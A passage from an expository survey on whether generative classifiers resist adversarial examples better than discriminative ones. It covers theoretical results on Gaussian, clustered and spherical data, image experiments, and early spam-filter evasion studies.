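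In one example, the data has 10,000 dimensions, very little noise and 100 clusters, half with each label. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other and 141 apart. A robust network can use one hidden unit per cluster, active only for inputs near that cluster. Changing the network's label at a centre takes an L2 perturbation of about 71, half the distance to a centre with the other label. No classifier could require a larger perturbation at both centres.

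A linear classifier can also label these data correctly if its weights are the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones. But its score responds to all 100 cluster directions, so an attacker can cancel it by moving the input by 1 in each of them. The L2 length of that move is only √100 = 10.

Frei and colleagues prove that the networks training converges to share this weakness, even though they are not linear. A perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's label for nearly every input, whereas the robust network withstands perturbations of order √d. The same perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the label, works on all these inputs and on every network that training might converge to, regardless of the network's width.

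The proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, run until the network settles. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed ordinary gradient descent from a small random start, with cluster centres exactly at right angles. They prove that the weights of each hidden unit become roughly an average of cluster centres. They also found that if the training labels name the individual cluster instead of just the class, the network learns the clusters separately, and the resulting two-class classifier is about as robust as possible. That network is still discriminative, so the fragility in this setting comes from how little information the two-class labels give about the clusters, and finer labels can remedy it without a density model.

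### How much depends on the noise assumption

A generative classifier avoids a tilted boundary only if it makes suitable assumptions about noise. Suppose the two classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in the second. Normal discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix estimates these variances from the data. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, it weights each one by the difference between the class means divided by the variance. The first weight is 2/1 = 2. If the estimated means differ by 0.00002 in the second coordinate, its weight is 0.00002/0.000001 = 20. The weights (2, 20) give the same tilted boundary as (1, 10).

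With 5,000 training examples per class, sampling error typically produces a difference of that size even when the true means are identical. So a generative classifier of the correct form, fitted to a fair amount of data, can end up with the fragile boundary. Assuming a minimum amount of noise in every direction would prevent this.

The assumption fails differently on the clustered data. A generative classifier that fits one round Gaussian to each class centers it at the average of that class's clusters. This is the nearest-centroid classifier, which Tanay and Griffin treat as the least vulnerable linear choice. In the example with 100 clusters, the difference between the two class means points in exactly the direction an attacker needs, and a perturbation of length 10 is again enough to fool the classifier. Fitting a separate round Gaussian to each cluster would restore the robust boundary,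 but only because the model's structure would then match the data's.

Discriminative methods can use the same assumption. A penalty on large weights pushes an unused weight towards zero, so it too would turn (1, 10) into (1, 0). That penalty assumes that all directions are on the same scale, and Tanay and Griffin tested a case where they are not. They rescaled the images of 3s and 7s so that every direction of variation had the same variance, a standard step called whitening, and trained a regularised support vector machine on the result. It mislabelled only 1.5% of test images, but its weights were almost exactly at right angles to those of the nearest-centroid classifier, and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ to the original image could fool it.

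Adversarial training may work in a similar way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little. If so, the protection comes from making the classifier less sensitive to changes that should not matter, and a density model is only one way to do that.

### Are adversarial examples off the data manifold?

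The data manifold is the thin region of input space where real inputs are supposed to lie. The off-manifold conjecture is that adversarial examples lie outside this region. The adversarial example for the tilted boundary, at (0.99, −0.10), fits the conjecture. With a standard deviation of 0.001 in the second coordinate, it is about 99 standard deviations from any real input, and its density is lower by a factor of about e^4,900.

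*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) explains why generative classifiers would be harder to fool. The density that such a classifier computes for each class is closely related to the input's distance from that class's manifold. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", a perfect model should still give the picture an unusually low density as a dog, so the system could reject it.

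The conjecture alone is not enough for the argument, because the label depends only on the ratio of the class densities. In the tilted example, leaving the manifold lowers both densities by the same factor, so the low density does not protect the label. Low density helps only if the system can reject inputs, or if the density falls faster under the wrong class than under the right one.

### Errors on the concentric spheres

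*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the conjecture on data whose manifold was known exactly. Each class is spread evenly over one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The attack is projected gradient descent, but in place of the usual constraint, it rescales the input to its original length after each step. This keeps the input on its own sphere, so its true class and density do not change.

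Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so even a perfect density model would not flag them as unusual. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on these data, there is no hope of finding a characteristic that marks an adversarial example as tampered with.

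They also prove a limit that applies to any classifier, generative ones included. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share μ of a normal distribution. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, a region covering 1% of the sphere reaches nearly to the equator, so most points are close to it. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. Reducing the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance.

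This limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its hidden units and can therefore represent the true boundary exactly. When trained on 50 million points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. According to *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), suitably chosen features give an almost perfectly robust classifier on the spheres with a modest amount of data.

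Good features matter because simple distances are misleading here. The same work points out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the outer sphere because two random points on that sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner are only 1.64 apart. A density model that places a small round bump on every training point would fail in the same way. Frei and colleagues note, however, that the nearest-neighbour rule is robust on tightly clustered data, so the right assumption depends on the shape of the classes.

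The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but they are weaker evidence about photographs. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has a 499-dimensional surface, so an attacker can move in almost any direction without leaving it. The manifold of real images presumably has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Gilmer and colleagues also found that their limit does not explain the fragility of digit classifiers. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images, with an average L2 distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier to be much more robust without making fewer errors.

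### When an error on the manifold still has a low density

The attack on the spheres leaves the input's true density unchanged, but a system that rejects improbable inputs uses the density its own model assigns. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that the two densities can differ at exactly the inputs where the model is wrong. A generative classifier mislabels a point on the inner sphere when it gives that point a higher density under the outer class than under the inner one. This can happen in two ways. Suppose genuine inputs have log-densities of around −10 under their own class, and the system rejects any input whose log-density is below −20 under both classes.

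| Point on the inner sphere | Log-density under inner class | Log-density under outer class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical point | −10 | −60 | Correct label |
| Error because the right density is too low | −70 | −60 | Rejected |
| Error because the wrong density is too high | −10 | −5 | Wrong label, accepted |

In the second row, the model fails to cover part of the inner sphere, and the rejection threshold catches the error. A discriminative classifier has no equivalent signal. In the third row, the model gives a high density to the wrong class, so the threshold misses the error. Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect density model can make this kind of error, so their reply weakens the objection from the spheres but doesn't guarantee that the threshold will catch every error.

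*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) offers a different reply. If a model has the ways the data can vary built in, such as the fact that rotating a point on a sphere never changes its class, then training on one point is equivalent to training on the whole sphere. The model can then have adversarial examples only where the density is low. This restores the conjecture for idealised models, but the designer must first know every such variation, which is easy for spheres and very hard for photographs.

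### Information that a classifier may ignore

A discriminative classifier can do well using only part of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that a classifier separating spheres in 2,000 dimensions can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still make almost no errors. It only has to add up the squares of the remaining coordinates and compare the total with a threshold.

A classifier that ignores some coordinates is easy to fool without moving the point off its sphere, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains. The attacker takes a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the coordinates the classifier uses until their total falls below the threshold, and stretches the others to restore the original length. With radii of 1 and 1.3 and a threshold halfway between the typical totals for the two classes, this takes an L2 change of only about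 0.11. A model of each class that used every coordinate would detect that the overall length had not changed.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They built a network that can run backwards because none of its layers loses information. A few of its final outputs determine the label, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks.

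They then took the label outputs from one image and the ignored outputs from another, and ran the network backwards to construct an image that looked like the second but had exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based version of the attack had nearly the same effect on a standard ResNet-152. A second classifier trained only on the ignored outputs of the MNIST network was more accurate than the original, so the network had preserved evidence about the class without using it.

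Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. To test this, they added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no training errors but mislabelled 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel, while their invertible network mislabelled 57.1%. They then changed the invertible network's loss to penalise information about the label in the outputs not used for classification, and to fit a density to those outputs, which reduced the error to 34.7%. These changes move the network partway towards a generative classifier, but because they were made together, the improvement cannot be credited to the density alone.

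In most of these results, the true class changes while the classifier's output stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can count as either kind of failure. For example, a picture of a 7 that produces the outputs of a 3 is an ordinary adversarial example if one starts from a real 7. But the distance from that real 7 may be large, so the constructed images do not show that ignoring information makes networks vulnerable to small changes. The experiment with the extra pixel comes closer to showing this, because removing one pixel is a small change under the L2 norm.

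### Being swayed by every pixel

One argument for generative classifiers, given by Fetaya and colleagues, is that a density model might be harder to fool because it cannot discard any information in the input. The argument's weakness is its assumption that a model that uses every pixel also uses them well. If every pixel affects the density, an attacker also has more pixels to exploit.

Naive Bayes models each class, but rarely used pixels can make it easy to fool. Suppose a pixel near the corner of the image is on in one out of 10,000 handwritten 3s and one out of 1,000 handwritten 7s. Turning it on adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the log-odds of a 7. Turning on seven such pixels adds 16, which multiplies the odds by about ten million, though the L2 size of the change is only 2.6. With around 6,000 training images of each digit, these frequencies would be estimated from a handful of images or none at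 all. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would give such pixels almost no weight, which would protect it in this case.

More flexible density models do not necessarily avoid the problem, because the label contributes very little to the quantity they are trained to maximise. Fetaya and colleagues split the logarithm of the joint probability of an image and its label into two parts:

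log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x).

With ten equally common classes, a generative model that assigns equal probability to each loses only ln 10, or about 2.3, on predicting the label. Its loss on the image itself runs to thousands. Slightly better modeling of textures and backgrounds can therefore improve the training score far more than learning to tell the classes apart.

The same difference in scale makes the label sensitive to small errors in the log-densities. In a ten-class problem, a classifier is 99.999% confident once one class's log-density exceeds every other class's by about 14. When the log-densities are in the thousands, an error of around 1% in one of them can be enough to reverse a confident decision. An attacker can look for perturbations that produce such errors, and can change any pixel to do so.

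## Would a perfect model of each class be robust?

A perfect model of each class would not always be robust, and it would assign the same labels as a perfect discriminative classifier. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior when applied to the true class-conditional distributions and priors. A discriminative classifier learns the same posterior if it is flexible enough to represent it and has unlimited training data. Both classifiers are then Bayes-optimal, and the same perturbations fool both. Any difference in robustness between the two kinds must therefore come from imperfections in real classifiers, such as those caused by limited data, false assumptions or imperfect training.

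The equivalence holds only where inputs occur. Where every class has zero density, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and a classifier can assign any label and still have perfect accuracy. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that when every possible input has exactly one correct label, a Bayes-optimal classifier is right everywhere and has no adversarial examples if the data cover the whole input space. If the data leave gaps, adversarial examples can exist there, as with the tilted boundary with weights (1, 10).

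When classes overlap, the same input can come from either class, and the Bayes-optimal classifier can be easy to fool even if the data leave no gaps.

### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which the most accurate classifier is extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. The features are independent given the label, so naive Bayes with the true parameters models the data exactly.

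Suppose p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. A single weak feature identifies the label only 54% of the time, but 900 of them together are very informative. The log-odds for class +1 are

2.94 × (strong feature) + 0.2 × (sum of the weak features),

where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05) and 0.2 is 2η. For an input of class +1, the weak features contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the strong feature adds or subtracts 2.94. The total has the wrong sign for only about 0.05% of inputs.

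An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the true label. For class +1, this moves their means from +0.1 to −0.1 and their average contribution from 18 to −18, which the strong feature cannot offset.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
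| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A classifier that used only the strong feature would keep its 95% accuracy even if the attacker shifted that feature too, because moving it from 1 to 0.8 does not change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this setting. If the attack budget is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound holds because the attack can shift the weak features by 2η, which gives them exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is right then has the same distribution as a genuine input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels one correctly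 must mislabel the other.

A perfect density model would not detect this attack either. The shift typically lowers log p(x) by 2.9, but log p(x) has a standard deviation of about 21 among genuine inputs. A threshold that caught half of the attacked inputs would also reject about 45% of the genuine ones. The system could instead refuse to answer whenever the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones. It would then refuse about 5% of genuine inputs, losing as many correct answers as a classifier that used only the strong feature.

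The Bayes-optimal classifier's new label is an error only if a shift of 0.2 per feature leaves the true class unchanged. That assumption is a judgement about what the features mean and does not follow from the densities. If a typical attacked input had arisen naturally, the odds would be more than three million to one in favour of the new label. Those odds do not hold for attacked inputs, because an attacker does not draw them from the distribution used to calculate the odds.

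Which features are robust also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget of just over 1, an attacker can flip the strong feature and reduce the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature to zero. A classifier that averages the weak features, which are fragile under L-infinity, would keep about 97.7% accuracy under the same budget, because reversing the average typically takes an L2 change of 3.

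Discriminative training leads to the same fragile solution unless it takes the attacker into account. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear support vector machine when the weak features are slightly more informative (η is at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p for any budget below 1. In their experiments with neural networks, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many. This would be expected if the trade-off comes from the data distribution rather than a shortage of examples.

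### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain features like the weak ones in the artificial task. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation of each input. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful.

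In the task above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 without an attack and 0.70 under an L-infinity budget of 0.2. The average of the weak features, suitably scaled, has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under the same attack. Training for accuracy alone favours the average because the loss doesn't measure how easily an attacker could reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by training networks on images that look mislabelled:

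1. Take a training image, for instance a dog, and choose another class as the target, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The new network learned to recognise real cats, which it could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to confuse one network. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the researchers chose the target classes at random. When they instead used a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example, the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong class, yet the new network still labelled 43.7% correctly. On a part of ImageNet grouped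 into a few broad classes, the corresponding figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

They also constructed training images that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the images from the features of an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. They conclude that fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

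These experiments show that photographs contain fragile but informative features and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial example comes from such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit these features.

Their theoretical example is a generative classifier. Each class is a Gaussian with mean μ or −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and the classifier fits μ and Σ by maximum likelihood. With unlimited data it recovers both exactly, so any remaining vulnerability comes from the true distribution. For a given total variance, vulnerability to an L2 attack is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction. As the variances become more unequal, an attacker can gain more by moving the input in a direction where the classes vary little.

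Ilyas and colleagues also asked what happens if the fit takes an L2 attacker into account. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, the estimated mean stays the same, but each variance s becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. With 1/λ = 0.01, a variance of 1 becomes 1.02, whereas a variance of one millionth becomes about 0.01, ten thousand times larger. The robust fit therefore deliberately gets the density wrong. It adds noise in the directions where the data vary least, which is the same remedy that would have straightened the tilted boundary.

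### Image datasets with a known optimal classifier

Nobody can check whether the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust on real photographs, because nobody knows the true densities. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) therefore fitted a separate model to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new training and test images from the two models. The fitted models are the true densities for these new images, so comparing them gives the optimal classifier. Richardson and Weiss built 12 datasets of faces and three of handwritten digits this way. The generated faces are somewhat blurred but recognisable.

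Each model is a mixture of many Gaussians. Each Gaussian spreads widely along a few directions (ten for faces, six for digits) and has only a little noise in the others. Together, the Gaussians form thin patches that approximate a curved data manifold.

Richardson and Weiss prove that the optimal classifier's robustness depends on how evenly the noise is spread. In the simplest case, the classes are two round Gaussians with the same small spread. The optimal boundary lies halfway between their means, so changing the label of almost any input takes a perturbation of about half the distance between the means. Their theorem for mixtures applies when all the Gaussians have the same noise and the same pattern of spread along their main directions. As the noise shrinks, almost every input can withstand any perturbation smaller than half the shortest distance between Gaussians of different classes.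 Neither result depends on the number of dimensions, so high dimension alone does not make the optimal classifier fragile.

The optimal classifier becomes fragile when one class is much narrower than the other in some direction. Suppose two equally common classes both have mean 0, but class A has standard deviation 0.01 and class B has standard deviation 1. The optimal rule picks class A for inputs within about 0.03 of zero and class B for everything else. It is right 98.7% of the time, but every input it assigns to class A is within about 0.03 of the boundary. As class A's variance in some direction approaches zero, while class B keeps some variance in every direction, almost every class A input gets arbitrarily close to the boundary. Richardson and Weiss point out that this makes even a classifier built on the true generative model arbitrarily vulnerable.

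They tested both cases on the images. In the symmetric datasets, every Gaussian had noise with standard deviation 0.01. In the asymmetric ones, they added to each class a broad Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. Fooling the optimal male/female classifier took an average L2 change of 3.3 on the symmetric data and 0.9 on the asymmetric data. For the classifier separating the digits 0 and 6, the average was 3.0 on the symmetric data and 0.5 on the asymmetric data. On faces, changes below about 1.5 were nearly invisible, while changes of around 3 clearly altered the image.

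They then trained three discriminative classifiers on images from the symmetric datasets, where a robust and perfectly accurate classifier is known to exist. The three were a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type for images; a linear support vector machine (SVM); and an RBF SVM, which compares an input with stored training images using a similarity that decreases with distance. The table gives the average L2 change that fooled each classifier in five of the 15 tasks.

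| Task | Optimal classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNNs labelled 98% to 100% of unperturbed images correctly but were less robust than the optimal classifier in all 15 tasks. Wider and deeper networks were no more robust, nor were networks trained on up to a million images. Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that can be adjusted to favour accuracy or robustness. The only setting that made the network robust reduced its accuracy considerably. In these tasks, the fragility comes from how the networks learn, since a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the same data.

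The results for the RBF SVM are less reliable. Although the attacker had no limit on the size of the change, the attack failed on between 8% and 26% of images in the face datasets. This may indicate gradient masking, which is plausible because an RBF similarity becomes almost flat far from the training images. The averages include only successful attacks, so a better attack might find smaller changes. The RBF SVM averaged only 95% clean accuracy on the face datasets, where the optimal classifier made no errors.

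These experiments do not compare generative with discriminative learning. Richardson and Weiss gave the optimal classifier the true densities instead of estimating them from the sampled images, as a real generative classifier would have to. The most robust classifier that learned from the samples, the RBF SVM, was discriminative. Richardson and Weiss also trained CNNs and SVMs on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the RBF SVM again needed the largest perturbations to change its predictions. The optimal classifier for these real images is unknown, so the results do not show how much of the CNNs' vulnerability was avoidable.

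### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool half the time

In practice, a generative classifier can at best come close to the true densities. Researchers usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average of log(p/q) over inputs drawn from the true distribution p, where q is the model. It is zero only if the two are identical, and maximum-likelihood training tries to reduce it. Fetaya and colleagues prove that even when the true densities give a robust classifier, a model very close to them can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. This holds even if KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are both tiny and the system is allowed to reject inputs with a low density.

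Their counterexample uses shells around the origin in d dimensions. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over points whose distance from the origin is between a and b. The two classes are equally common, and their true densities are

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ),

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3).

Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies much further out. Both classes occasionally produce a point inside the unit ball, but λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, so a point there almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model is exactly right about class 1 and slightly wrong about class 0, which it spreads evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ:

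q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ), q(x|1) = p(x|1).

The model gets the label wrong inside the unit ball when d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.00001. In 200 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.1 has 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The model therefore places about one part in 190 million of class 0 inside the unit ball, when the true share is 1%. The true probability of class 0 there is 0.01/0.01001, or 99.9%, but the model gives class 1 a probability of 99.95%.

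The divergences barely register this error. The model is exact for class 1, so only class 0 contributes, and it makes up half the data:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ [0.01 × ln(0.01 × 1.1²⁰⁰) + 0.99 × ln 0.99] ≈ 0.067,

KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ × ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.005.

Researchers usually report an image model's loss in bits per dimension, and the larger divergence is about 0.0005 in that unit. Fetaya and colleagues report the losses of their own image models to two decimal places, which would hide a difference of this size.

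An attacker can take an input in the thin shell and shrink it towards the origin until its length is just below 1. The change is never much more than 0.1. The true class is still 0, but the model now assigns the input to class 1 with high confidence. The model's density for the input rises about 1,900-fold, so rejecting low-density inputs does not catch the attack. The shell contains 99% of class 0, so the attack works on 49.5% of all inputs, although the model mislabels only 0.5% of inputs without an attack.

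The proposition holds for any desired closeness, perturbation size and confidence level, provided the dimension is high enough. For example, with 2,000 dimensions, λ₁ = 0.00001 and λ₂ = 0.00000001, KL(p‖q) falls to about 0.0009, yet the attack works on almost exactly half of the inputs. A training set of 50,000 examples would contain an average of only 0.25 points from the unit ball, so there would be little or no data to correct the model's error.

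KL divergence does not reflect the problem because it averages over inputs, and few inputs fall inside the unit ball. An attacker needs only a region close to many inputs, and even a region containing few inputs can be that close, as on the concentric spheres. But here the Bayes-optimal classifier resists the attack, so the vulnerability comes from the model. A discriminative classifier could avoid it without modeling the density inside the unit ball. If it only checked whether an input's length exceeds 1.5, it would mislabel about 0.0005% of inputs and could withstand any perturbation smaller than 0.4 on the rest.

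Fetaya and colleagues chose both the data and the error for their counterexample, so it does not show that trained models make this kind of error. It does rule out any general guarantee of robustness based only on a small KL divergence. Such a guarantee would also need an assumption about the shape of the classes or about where the model's errors can occur.

### The best classifier under attack

For minimising errors under attack, the right target is the adversarial Bayes classifier, which minimises the share of inputs that an attacker with a given budget can get mislabelled. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the wrong target, even with perfect densities. In the task with 900 weak features and an L-infinity budget of 0.2, using the strong feature alone is optimal under attack, because it reaches 95% robust accuracy and the trade-off proved by Tsipras and colleagues shows that no classifier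 can exceed that.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the two optimal classifiers may differ considerably and describes the exact difference as an open question. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, answers part of it for inputs that are single numbers. An adversarial Bayes classifier always exists, but it is harder to find than the ordinary one because, with an attacker, the label at one point also affects every input within ε of it. One therefore has to choose all the labels together, rather than choosing the best label for each input separately.

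For a boundary at a, with class 1 to its right and class 0 to its left, the ordinary condition is p₁(a) = p₀(a), where each density includes the prior of its class. If the densities are continuous and the boundaries are more than 2ε apart, Frank's condition under attack is

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

An attacker can push class 1 inputs across the boundary at a from as far as a + ε, and class 0 inputs from as far as a − ε. Moving the boundary slightly to the right exposes more class 1 inputs near a + ε and protects more class 0 inputs near a − ε. At the best position, these two effects balance.

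For the classes with means +1 and −1 and equal priors, the best boundary is at 0 with or without an attack. If 90% of inputs belong to class +1, the ordinary boundary is at −1.10, while the adversarial one for ε = 0.5 is at −2.20. Moving the boundary reduces the error under attack from 12.2% to 9.9% but raises the ordinary error from 7.0% to 8.9%. The error under attack falls because the new boundary assigns more inputs to class +1, but this mislabels 88% of the rarer class even without an attack. A low average error under attack can therefore hide a very poor result for one class.

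Frank finds that the two kinds of boundary often lie within ε of each other and proves that they do for some families of distributions, including those in which each input can belong to only one class. The Gaussian example is an exception, with boundaries 1.10 apart.

There can also be several adversarial Bayes classifiers with different clean accuracy. In one of Frank's examples, a rare class makes up 10% of the data and lies evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. The common class is spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. For ε = 1/8, the error rates are:

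| Where the classifier predicts the rare class | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1/4 and 1/4 (Bayes-optimal) | 0% | 20% |
| Nowhere | 10% | 10% |
| Between −1/8 and 1/8 | 5% | 10% |

A classifier that never predicts the rare class and one that predicts it only between −1/8 and 1/8 do equally well under attack, but the second makes half as many errors on ordinary inputs. Choosing the more accurate of two equally robust classifiers may therefore recover some of the accuracy that a robust classifier appears to lose.

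A perfect generative model contains the densities needed to find these classifiers, but applying Bayes' rule to it gives the Bayes-optimal classifier instead. Adversarial training targets the error under attack directly, but does not always minimize it. In follow-up work, Frank reports that for data with a continuous density, adversarial training with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error under attack only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, apart from differences that never affect that error.

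## What happened when the first generative classifiers were attacked?

Most of the first generative classifiers failed once somebody attacked them carefully. Spammers were evading naive Bayes filters in the early 2000s, and in 2020 an adaptive attack cut the accuracy of a prominent deep generative classifier to below 5%. A model of handwritten digits called Analysis by Synthesis did much better against its designers' own attacks, and it has a partial guarantee that holds for any attack.

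### Evading spam filters

Naive Bayes was once the standard spam filter, so spammers were attacking a generative classifier years before researchers studied adversarial images. They broke up suspicious words with punctuation and padded their messages with words typical of ordinary mail.

Padding works because naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word separately. For example, inserting a word that appears in 20% of ordinary mail and 2% of spam lowers the log-odds of spam by 2.5. If a message has log-odds of 20, the model's estimated odds of spam are nearly 500 million to one, but eight such words are enough to get it past the filter.

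*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows all of the filter's parameters. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added, so the spammer can add up to 20 words to get a message through without losing points overall. The spammer looks for the change that gets the message past the filter and loses the fewest points. A spammer who can only add words starts with the most effective ones.

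They tested the attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 got through.

| What the spammer may do | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by a filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
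| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter in the last column starts from the naive Bayes model of unaltered spam and computes how the spammer would change each message. The probability of receiving a message x′ as spam is then the sum of p(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′. A message that only just passes the old filter becomes more suspicious, because many disguised messages would look like it. A message that the old filter would block, but that a spammer could easily disguise, becomes less suspicious, because a spammer would have disguised it. When the spammer added words, this filter blocked no legitimate messages, whereas naive Bayes had blocked two.

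The improved filter is still generative, but it models the messages that arrive under attack instead of those in the training set. Li and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, which has the same limitation. The filter is designed for one particular attack, and Dalvi and colleagues tested it against that attack. They also let the filter and a spammer who could only add words adapt to each other for many rounds, and the two never settled into a stable state. Words that helped the spammer in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. Once the spammer dropped them, they became useful again.

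### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

Spammers rarely know a filter's parameters, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume they do. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they asked how well a spammer could do with less information. This was an early test of a generative-discriminative pair under attack, with naive Bayes and logistic regression trained on the same half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users.

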